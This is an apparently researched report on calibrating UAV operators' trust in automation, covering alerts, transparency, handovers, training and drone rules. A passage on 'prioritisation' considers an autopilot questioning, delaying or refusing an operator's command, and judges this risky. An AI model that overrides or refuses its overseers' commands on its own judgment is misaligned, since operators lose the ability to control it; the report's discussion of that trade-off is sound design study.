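Tightening the alert setting from 1% to 0.1% removes about 900 false alerts but misses about five more conflicts. Whether this makes flying safer depends on how operators respond. If they act in time on 98% of the real alerts at the stricter setting, they resolve about 92 conflicts. To match that at the looser setting, they would have to act in time on at least 93% of the real alerts, despite ten times as many false ones. In the UAV simulation by Wickens and colleagues, busy student pilots were slow to respond to an aid prone to false alarms, so operators could easily resolve fewer conflicts at the looser setting.

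A better detector would avoid much of this trade-off. If the alert sounded only when two independent checks agreed, each as good as the original, it would catch 98 of the 100 conflicts with only 10 false alerts. In practice, the checks would rarely be fully independent, since two airspeed sensors, for example, can ice up in the same cloud.

Another option is to grade the alerts. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did better with graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", than with a single alarm. In the collision example, a designer could give a caution at the 1% threshold and a full warning at the 0.1% threshold. About half the warnings would be real, compared with about one in 180 of the cautions that did not become warnings, so a caution should prompt nothing more disruptive than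 a glance at the traffic display.

### Working out the cause

Once operators have noticed a problem, they need to understand what the automation is doing about it. Transparency is the extent to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It usually helps people use good advice, but it is much less reliable at helping them catch bad advice.

In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, bar graphs showed how the aid had calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol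 was missing from the graph, so an attentive participant could find the mistake.

With the graphs, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments using the same or a very similar task and found the same pattern. It also found that greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid.

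In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people managed several uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency made them less likely to reject wrong advice and poorer at telling it from right advice, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. A review by Bhaskara for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group also noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

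More encouragingly, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which transparency made operators better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. It also cites some evidence that operators began evasive UAV manoeuvres sooner when the automation was more transparent.

The automation's reliability may explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, also summarised in the 2024 paper, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. The researchers suspected that people with the more reliable aid did not examine the explanation closely enough. Operators whose autopilot almost never fails might examine explanations even less closely.

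A display that explains the autopilot's actions should also give operators data to check the explanation against. In the airspeed failure, a message that the autopilot is raising the nose because the aircraft is flying at 70 knots would accurately explain the action, but it would repeat the false airspeed reading. An operator who read only that message might well accept it. If the same panel showed that ground speed and engine power did not fit 70 knots, the operator would have a reason to doubt the reading. An experiment could compare the two panels by counting how many false readings operators catch with each.

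### Deciding whether to step in

An operator who understands the fault still has to judge whether the automation or their own intervention is more likely to save the aircraft. Some designers try to help by showing how confident the automation is. In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants saw the aid's advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When the label was "somewhat" confident, participants rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its right advice.

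A confidence label is most useful when it changes which choice is better. With two options, advice that is 60% likely to be right is still better than its opposite, so someone with no other information should accept it. In a study of in-flight icing by McGuirl and Sarter, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less prone to follow wrong advice, and many rejected all low-confidence advice, a crude rule that would have been right 75% of the time. A UAV operator needs to compare the automation's chance of success with their own. If the fallback mode would save the aircraft 60% of the time and the operator would save it 40% of the time, a low-confidence label could lead the operator to take over and lower the chance of saving the aircraft.

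Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a simulated ship-collision task. Explaining the aid's rules beforehand worked better. In an earlier version of the task, participants followed the aid 71% of the time, although it was 87% reliable. They followed it 89% of the time when it recommended passing behind the other ship, as the collision regulations they had learned required, but only 63% of the time when it did not. Pharmer and colleagues then built the regulations into the aid and told 72 new participants that they had done so. Compliance rose and the manoeuvres became safer.

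The explanation may not be the only reason participants followed the aid more often, because the researchers had also changed the aid. Its advice now agreed more often with the rule participants knew, which might alone explain the increase. Still, operators can read an explanation before a flight without losing time during an emergency.

During an emergency, operators also need to know how much height the aircraft has left. The ScanEagle in Queensland began its last stall with less height than it had lost in the one before. A display that compared the height needed to recover with the height remaining would have shown the crew that the aircraft was too low to risk another stall while they finished the checklist.

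### Handing over control

The last step is the transfer of control between operator and automation, in either direction. Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person is overloaded and hands them back when the person has too little to do. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army, tested whether this automation should show its reasons for a transfer and whether it should request the person's approval first.

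Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, each completed four 10-minute sessions on the MATB. The software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. In the "transparent" sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds for switching automation on and off. In the "opaque" sessions, aviators saw only the automation switches. In the "voluntary" sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest turning automation on or off, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the "forced" sessions, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. The automation performed each task at about 80% to 85% of a perfect score.

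Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and impaired multitasking, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their averages do not fit this conclusion well. The table gives some of these averages, with performance scores converted back so that higher is better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
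| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring of warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Aviators multitasked more efficiently, monitored the lights better and predicted events better with the panel, all by statistically significant margins. Only their understanding of the situation was significantly better without it. Reported workload was much the same. The claim about workload is based on a test that combined ten measures (p = 0.002). Such a test can show that results differed between the two displays, but only the individual measures can show which display was better. Unless the published averages are mislabelled,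 they give designers little reason to hide the panel.

The case for letting the operator decide is stronger. Understanding averaged about 0.84 in the voluntary sessions and 0.64 in the forced ones, and radio scores were also higher in the voluntary sessions. However, one of the questions measuring understanding was which tasks had recently been automated, and operators who had automated them themselves would find that easier to remember.

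Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers improved trust, although their trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. Their evidence comes mainly from where aviators looked. In the forced sessions, aviators spent more time watching tasks that the automation was doing, especially the fuel task. But aviators who choose which task to hand over may pick one they feel able to ignore, and watching automation that makes regular mistakes can be good practice rather than a sign of distrust.

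In the forced sessions, changes were made without the operator's permission and the operator could not undo them. A designer could separate these two features. A UAV's fallback mode may have to engage before an operator on a satellite link could answer a prompt, but it could immediately show that it had engaged and why, and let the operator cancel it. Vogl and colleagues accept forced changes in emergencies if the system gives a clear reason and a quick way to reverse the change, but their experiment did not test this.

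Giving control to the operator requires more preparation. An operator who takes over after an airspeed sensor fails needs to know the nose angle and engine power the autopilot was holding, which readings are unreliable, and which automatic functions are still running. Otherwise, their first command may undo whatever was keeping the aircraft stable. The Army experiment offers little guidance on handovers after a fault, because workload triggered its handovers.

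### Designing the process of trusting

Designers who add alerts, explanations and confidence labels assume that operators will trust the automation appropriately if they get the right information at the right time. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not the Lee of Lee and See) argue that information is not enough for complex work. People doing such work never have all the information and often have to decide without it. Giving them more can overwhelm them, and they may then let the machine decide and stop feeling responsible for the decision.

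Chiou and Lee therefore want designers to consider how a person and a machine respond to each other over time. Rather than a particular level of trust, they seek a working relationship in which trust can grow, weaken and recover as conditions change. For this, a machine needs "responsivity", their term for the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. The table lists their five working criteria, with an invented example of how each applies to the failed sensor.

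| Criterion | What it requires | In the sensor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The machine has what it needs for the task and gives timely notice when it does not | The autopilot reports that it has lost reliable airspeed |
| Human-centred | It anticipates the person's needs and notices what they have missed | It repeats the warning if the operator has not responded |
| Collaboration | It is clear who is doing what | The display shows that the autopilot has the nose angle and the operator has the route |
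| Contextualisation | It takes account of changes in its surroundings and in itself | It links the bad reading to icing conditions |
| Prioritisation | It puts shared goals first, even over the operator's immediate one | It asks for confirmation before a command that could cause a stall |

These criteria are a starting point for research. The project team listed 15 known problems in work with machines and grouped them into the five criteria. They then searched the literature, found 2,981 titles and prioritized 315. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for every criterion, but they had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring system and tested it with participants. Nobody can yet use the criteria to show that one control station is better than another.

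Prioritisation is also risky. When the Watchkeeper pilot at Aberporth cut the engine at 40 feet, an autopilot that refused the command would have saved the aircraft, but the same refusal a few seconds earlier, on the runway, might have caused an overrun. Designers would have to decide in advance which commands the automation may question, delay or refuse, and in which phases of flight.

Calibration still matters under this approach, because at some point the operator either waits or steps in, and the aircraft's safety may depend on that choice. Chiou and Lee also draw attention to what happens between such choices. A test could measure, for instance, how soon operators stop relying on speed control after a sensor fault, whether they keep using the navigation, and how soon they rely on speed control again after a repair.

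### Should the design depend on the operator?

Grindley and colleagues suggested tailoring UAV systems to operators' experience, after finding that operators with more hours flying crewed aircraft rated UAVs lower. Tailoring is worthwhile only if different operators do better with different designs. A clear warning that the airspeed reading is unreliable, for example, should help both former pilots and other operators, so there is no reason to give it to only one group.

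Suppose, however, that there are two equally common kinds of operator, and two displays that suit them differently. The figures are invented and show how many aircraft the operators recover in 100 sensor failures.

| | First kind of operator | Second kind of operator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses display A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Everyone uses display B | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Everyone uses the display that suits them | 90 | 86 | 88 |

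Perfect tailoring saves three more aircraft per 100 failures. The benefit shrinks quickly if the designer cannot tell which kind of operator is which.

Flying background is easy to record, but it is an imprecise guide to which display suits an operator. Suppose the better display for each person depends on how they rate UAVs, and former pilots' ratings are 0.66 standard deviations lower on average. If the better display changes at the rating halfway between the two group averages, assigning displays by background would give about 37% of people the wrong one. The average would then be 85.8 recoveries, less than one more than if everyone had the same display. A modest improvement to either display would raise the average more.

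A questionnaire measures the individual, but its scores may not predict how that person uses automation. Ranes and colleagues found no significant link between aviators' propensity scores and their use of automation, and Pharmer and colleagues found only fairly low correlations between trust and compliance in both their experiments. If scores and use had a correlation of 0.2, sorting people into high and low scorers would put about 44% of them in the wrong half for use, compared with 50% if they were sorted by coin toss. Operators might also change their answers once they knew the answers determined their display.

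Observed behaviour is more promising because it is closer to what the designer wants to change. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a computer model of how people decide whether to rely on an assistant for visual search in a UAV interface. The model matched people's reliance decisions well, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to people's own ratings. A control station with such a model might detect when an operator expects too much of a function and show them that function's record.

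A display that adapts to an operator's behaviour would first need a lot of data on that behaviour. Suppose a typical operator misses 30% of simulated faults, and the display gives extra help to anyone who misses at least five out of ten. About 15% of typical operators would get that help by chance. On real flights, where faults are rare, collecting even ten could take years. A changing display may also confuse the operator, who then has to keep track of it as well as the aircraft.

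Operators could instead choose how much transparency they get. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time. When participants could choose between higher and lower transparency for each mission, they chose higher on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. Participants differed greatly. In the second experiment, 21 never chose higher transparency and 12 always did. In the first, participants tended to choose it for missions they thought harder.

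Letting participants choose their display did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them a fixed one. Choice was associated with higher workload in the first experiment. In the second, it produced more trust than the fixed low-transparency display, without a matching gain in accuracy. These results suggest that people may not know which display will help them most, although the participants were novices and experienced operators might choose better.

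A single design for all operators is the better default for information they need in an emergency, such as whether the fallback mode has engaged, which data are unreliable and who has control. Operators share control stations, and someone who takes over during a sensor failure should not have to work out why the previous operator's screen has no airspeed warning. Designers can leave other settings, such as the volume of the engine sound, to personal preference.

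## Choosing, training and staffing the people who oversee

The US armed forces have differed on whether UAV operators should first learn to fly crewed aircraft. In 2020 the Navy required crewed flight training for operators of its larger UAVs, while the Air Force already had a course for recruits with little or no flying experience. Grindley and colleagues found that operators with more hours in crewed aircraft rate UAVs lower. Few studies have compared whether these operators make better decisions than those with fewer hours, which is what an employer needs to know.

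### Pilots, gamers and everyone else

Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*, compared professional pilots, private pilots, video game players and a control group who neither flew nor played video games, with 15 people in each group. Participants watched a 33-minute video of a simulated UAV carrying cargo from Liverpool to Blackpool. The video stopped 21 times, and each time they had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses, two of which were always leaving the automation in control and flying manually. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Two expert UAV pilots had verified the best response to each event, and a third of the events counted as highly dangerous.

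The last column shows how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy in the dangerous events. A value of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

| Group | Right decisions | Average confidence | Match in dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.5 of 21 (64%) | 7.0 | −0.10 |
| Video game players | 14.8 of 21 (70%) | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 of 21 (72%) | 7.6 | 0.09 |
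| Professional pilots | 15.7 of 21 (75%) | 8.6 | 0.04 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.24), but with 15 people in each, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Professional pilots made 2.2 more correct decisions than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 4.6, so their advantage could be anywhere from nothing to more than a fifth of all the decisions. They made only 0.9 more than the gamers, with an interval from about −0.9 to 2.6.

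Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that gamers could be a good source of operators, because their confidence followed their accuracy best when the danger was high. They also describe gamers as less overconfident, but the data don't establish either point. The groups did not differ significantly in how the match between confidence and accuracy changed with danger (p = 0.25), and each person's figure for dangerous events came from only seven decisions.

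The match also doesn't measure how confident people are overall. Someone who rates every right decision 10 and every wrong one 9 has a perfect match but is far too sure of the wrong ones. As a rough check, if a rating of 8 means an 80% chance of being right, gamers overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, professional pilots by 11, the control group by 6 and private pilots by 3.5.

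Another of the paper's findings probably results from adding up confidence ratings instead of averaging them. The researchers report that people were much more confident when they left the UAV in control than when they intervened, and see this as possible evidence of a bias towards automation. For the seven low-danger events, confidence totalled 39.2 for automated decisions and 17.2 for manual ones, but there seem to have been more automated decisions. Professional pilots' totals were 43.6 and 19.2, and no single rating could exceed 10, so if the split was the same for everyone, five decisions were automated and two were manual. On that split, confidence averaged 7.8 for automated decisions and 8.6 for manual ones. In the high-danger events, the two averages were almost equal.

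The experiment also left out the first part of an operator's job, noticing that something is wrong, because the video stopped whenever a decision was due.

In *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Stutts (2020) tested how people from different backgrounds detect faults while controlling several UAVs. Aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and non-gamers did worse. All three groups took longer to respond to cyber events, in which an intruder interferes with the system. Stutts suggests that the results could inform a debate about the Navy's crewed-flight requirement.

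Gaming experience was also associated with better performance and less distress in Lin's *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (2017). Participants used one of two intermediate levels of automation to supervise several simulated UAVs, with tasks that included analysing images and authorising weapon releases. The level affected how much they relied on the automation but not how hard the work felt. Men and women differed in some measures of performance and stress, but these differences were no longer significant once Lin controlled for gaming experience.

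Games may not have caused any of these advantages, since people who are quick with screens may be more likely to take up gaming. The gamers in the cargo experiment were also younger than the professional pilots, with an average age of 22 compared with 46.

Personality is no better for choosing operators. In the cargo experiment, people who scored higher on neuroticism were less confident (a correlation of −0.42) and more conscientious people were more confident (0.37), but no personality measure was significantly related to accuracy. Wheatcroft and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in selecting trainees who score low on neuroticism, though this might produce operators who are more confident but no more accurate.

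On this evidence, requiring experience in crewed aircraft would exclude many people who might do the job equally well. A better selection test would be a sample of the work, with simulated faults that applicants have to notice. For some of these faults, the right response should be to leave the automation alone.

### Practising when to wait

Everyday flying gives operators poor feedback on their interventions. Someone who takes over after a sensor fault and lands safely may feel vindicated, although the automation might have landed just as safely. A simulator can rerun the same fault with the automation left in control. The takeover was unnecessary if the aircraft lost 300 feet under the operator and only 100 in the rerun's fallback mode, but justified if the rerun ends in a stall. A rerun can also show an operator who waited too long what an earlier command would have achieved.

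The choice of faults matters too. If every simulated failure requires a takeover, trainees can get full marks by always taking over, and they may do the same on a real flight. A set of exercises on the airspeed sensor could instead include these four:

| What happens | What the automation does | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The reading jumps and the fallback engages | Holds a safe nose angle and engine power | Wait and keep watching |
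| The reading jumps and the fallback does not engage | Raises the nose | Engage the fallback |
| The reading drifts slowly and no alert sounds | Follows the false reading | Compare it with other data, then engage the fallback |
| An alert sounds but all the readings agree | Flies normally | Check, then leave it alone |

To do well, trainees would need to know what the fallback does and how to tell whether it has engaged. They would also practise with partial failures, in which they should still trust some functions.

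Researchers have tested only parts of this approach. Feedback in Shaw's experiment improved trust ratings but barely improved decisions, and explaining an aid's rules may have raised compliance in the experiment by Pharmer and colleagues. The recommendation to practise with failures of different severity comes from interviews by Grindley and colleagues. Training after the ScanEagle crash in Queensland included simulated failures, but there was no comparison group to show whether such practice improves decisions.

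A proper test would train one group with mixed faults and reruns and another with standard emergencies. Some weeks later, both groups would face faults they had not seen, and researchers would count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones. This later session should include long quiet periods, because a trainee who has just dealt with a fault every ten minutes is likely to be unusually alert.

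Operators can also learn from each other's incidents. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 flying hours and each operator flies 500 hours a year. One operator would see such a fault about every two years, but a group of 40 who shared their experiences would hear about 20 a year. But if the group reviewed only crashes and near misses, its members would hear about the automation mostly when it had failed, and might come to trust it too little. Reviews should therefore include faults that the automation handled without help. This suggestion also needs testing.

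### The proposed US rules

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would allow routine UAV flights beyond visual line of sight, so the people responsible would not need to be able to see the aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final version has been under regulatory review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA is legally required to issue it by 7 December. A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final version would closely resemble the public draft.

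The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Some flights might have no coordinator, because according to NBAA (2025), a trade association for business aviation, the company operating the aircraft would have to assign one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required it. Whether a flight has a coordinator could therefore depend on the manufacturer's opinion of its own automation.

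Coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the aircraft directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry commenters objected to this, arguing that it removes human intervention as a safety backstop. The objection is weaker for faults that don't require direct control, such as a blocked pitot tube, which an operator can deal with by ordering the autopilot into its fallback mode. But the control station has to offer that command. If it only offered commands to hold position, return or land, a coordinator who had correctly diagnosed the fault might have no useful way to act on it.

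The experience requirement is modest. The training company Pilot Institute says coordinators would need five supervised hours with the particular make and model, and five hours every 12 months to stay current. If a UAV develops a fault once in 25 hours, as in the earlier hypothetical example, about 82% of new coordinators would complete their first five hours without seeing one. Coordinators would also train in subjects such as airspace and weather, which NBAA considers reasonable for people with aviation duties. NBAA also wants the FAA to set minimum qualifications for managers.

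Part 108 would set no single limit on how many aircraft a coordinator may supervise. Each coordinator could supervise only as many as they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The manufacturer would state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would judge each proposal to fly several aircraft individually. The draft's fleet limits, such as 100 aircraft under a package-delivery permit, apply to the company and not to each coordinator.

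Working hours also affect staffing. The draft limits shifts to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and requires ten hours of rest before a shift. NBAA would prefer each company to propose its own limits for the FAA to accept. The short experiments with several UAVs provide no evidence for either position.

### European rules and US weapons policy

The European Union's main regulation on UAV operations, 2019/947, makes a remote pilot responsible for the flight. As adopted in 2019, it defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Its "specific" category covers medium-risk flights, including many beyond visual line of sight. Remote pilots in that category must be able to manage the flight path and the automation, stay aware of the situation, manage their workload and, where relevant, hand over control. How many aircraft one person may supervise depends on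 the approval for the particular operation, because these competence requirements do not set a ratio of aircraft to pilots. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU and has since amended it.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and it sets no limit on the number of weapons one person may supervise. The directive calls for training that helps operators understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

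### Enough people for two faults at once

A company that has to show its coordinators can cope with emergencies needs to plan for overlapping faults. In the earlier example, where each fault takes five minutes to deal with, an operator supervising twelve UAVs gets a second fault while still dealing with the first about once every 57 hours. If four such operators work separately, this happens to one of them about once every 14 hours.

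Staff shortages are much rarer if any of the four can take over any of the 48 aircraft. A shortage then occurs only when a fifth fault begins while four others are in progress, which happens roughly once in 20,000 hours with the same figures.

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that faults occur independently and that a colleague can take over instantly. A colleague who has not been watching the UAV needs time to find out what is happening. Even so, the calculation suggests that a company should ask who will handle the second emergency before it increases the number of aircraft per person. Under Part 108, any colleague who might take over would need to be qualified on that make and model.

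A company could test its arrangements by simulating faults on two UAVs in quick succession during an otherwise quiet shift. It should measure how long the operator takes to attend to the second UAV and whether the operator's decisions get worse.

### Checking whether operators step in at the right times

None of these requirements measures how well calibrated an operator's trust is. The European competences and the Pentagon's training requirement come closest, because they concern how people manage automation or understand its limits. But an operator could explain an autopilot's limits perfectly in an exam and still wait too long to act when its airspeed sensor failed. Hours of experience are even weaker evidence of calibration, since a coordinator could complete the required five hours while trusting the UAV far too much if no fault occurred to reveal it.

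The records proposed under Part 108 would help only a little. According to the FAA's fact sheet, companies would record each flight's path, duration and assigned staff, as well as mechanical problems and training. They would also report events such as precautionary landings, loss of control and damage of more than $500. The fact sheet does not list interventions, so if a coordinator needlessly overrode the automation but completed the flight as planned, the records might not show the mistake.

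A company could keep a more useful log of its own, with a new entry for each fault or alert. If entries started only when the operator intervened, the log would miss the times when someone should have intervened and didn't. Each entry should record what the automation was doing, what the display showed, and when the operator first acted. Engineers could then rerun the event in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the operator had made the opposite choice about intervening. Some reruns will be inconclusive, and engineers should mark them as such in the log.

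Real faults are too rare to assess individual operators, so most of the evidence would have to come from unannounced simulator exercises. Even then, a short run of good results proves little. If an operator correctly intervenes in n exercises out of n, the highest miss rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 26% after ten exercises, 10% after 30 and 5% after 60. A company could reach 60 exercises sooner by combining ten operators' results, but it would then learn the group's average and could overlook one operator who often waits too long.

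The company could also measure calibration more directly by pausing some exercises and asking operators how likely the automation is to recover the aircraft. When they answer 80%, the automation should succeed in about eight cases out of ten. If it succeeds in only five, they trust it too much with that kind of fault. Asking about each function separately would show what operators should practise next.

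Managers also need to be careful how they use the results. If they criticise operators for unnecessary interventions but rarely discover missed ones, operators will learn to leave the automation alone. If they punish only missed interventions, operators will take over whenever they are unsure.
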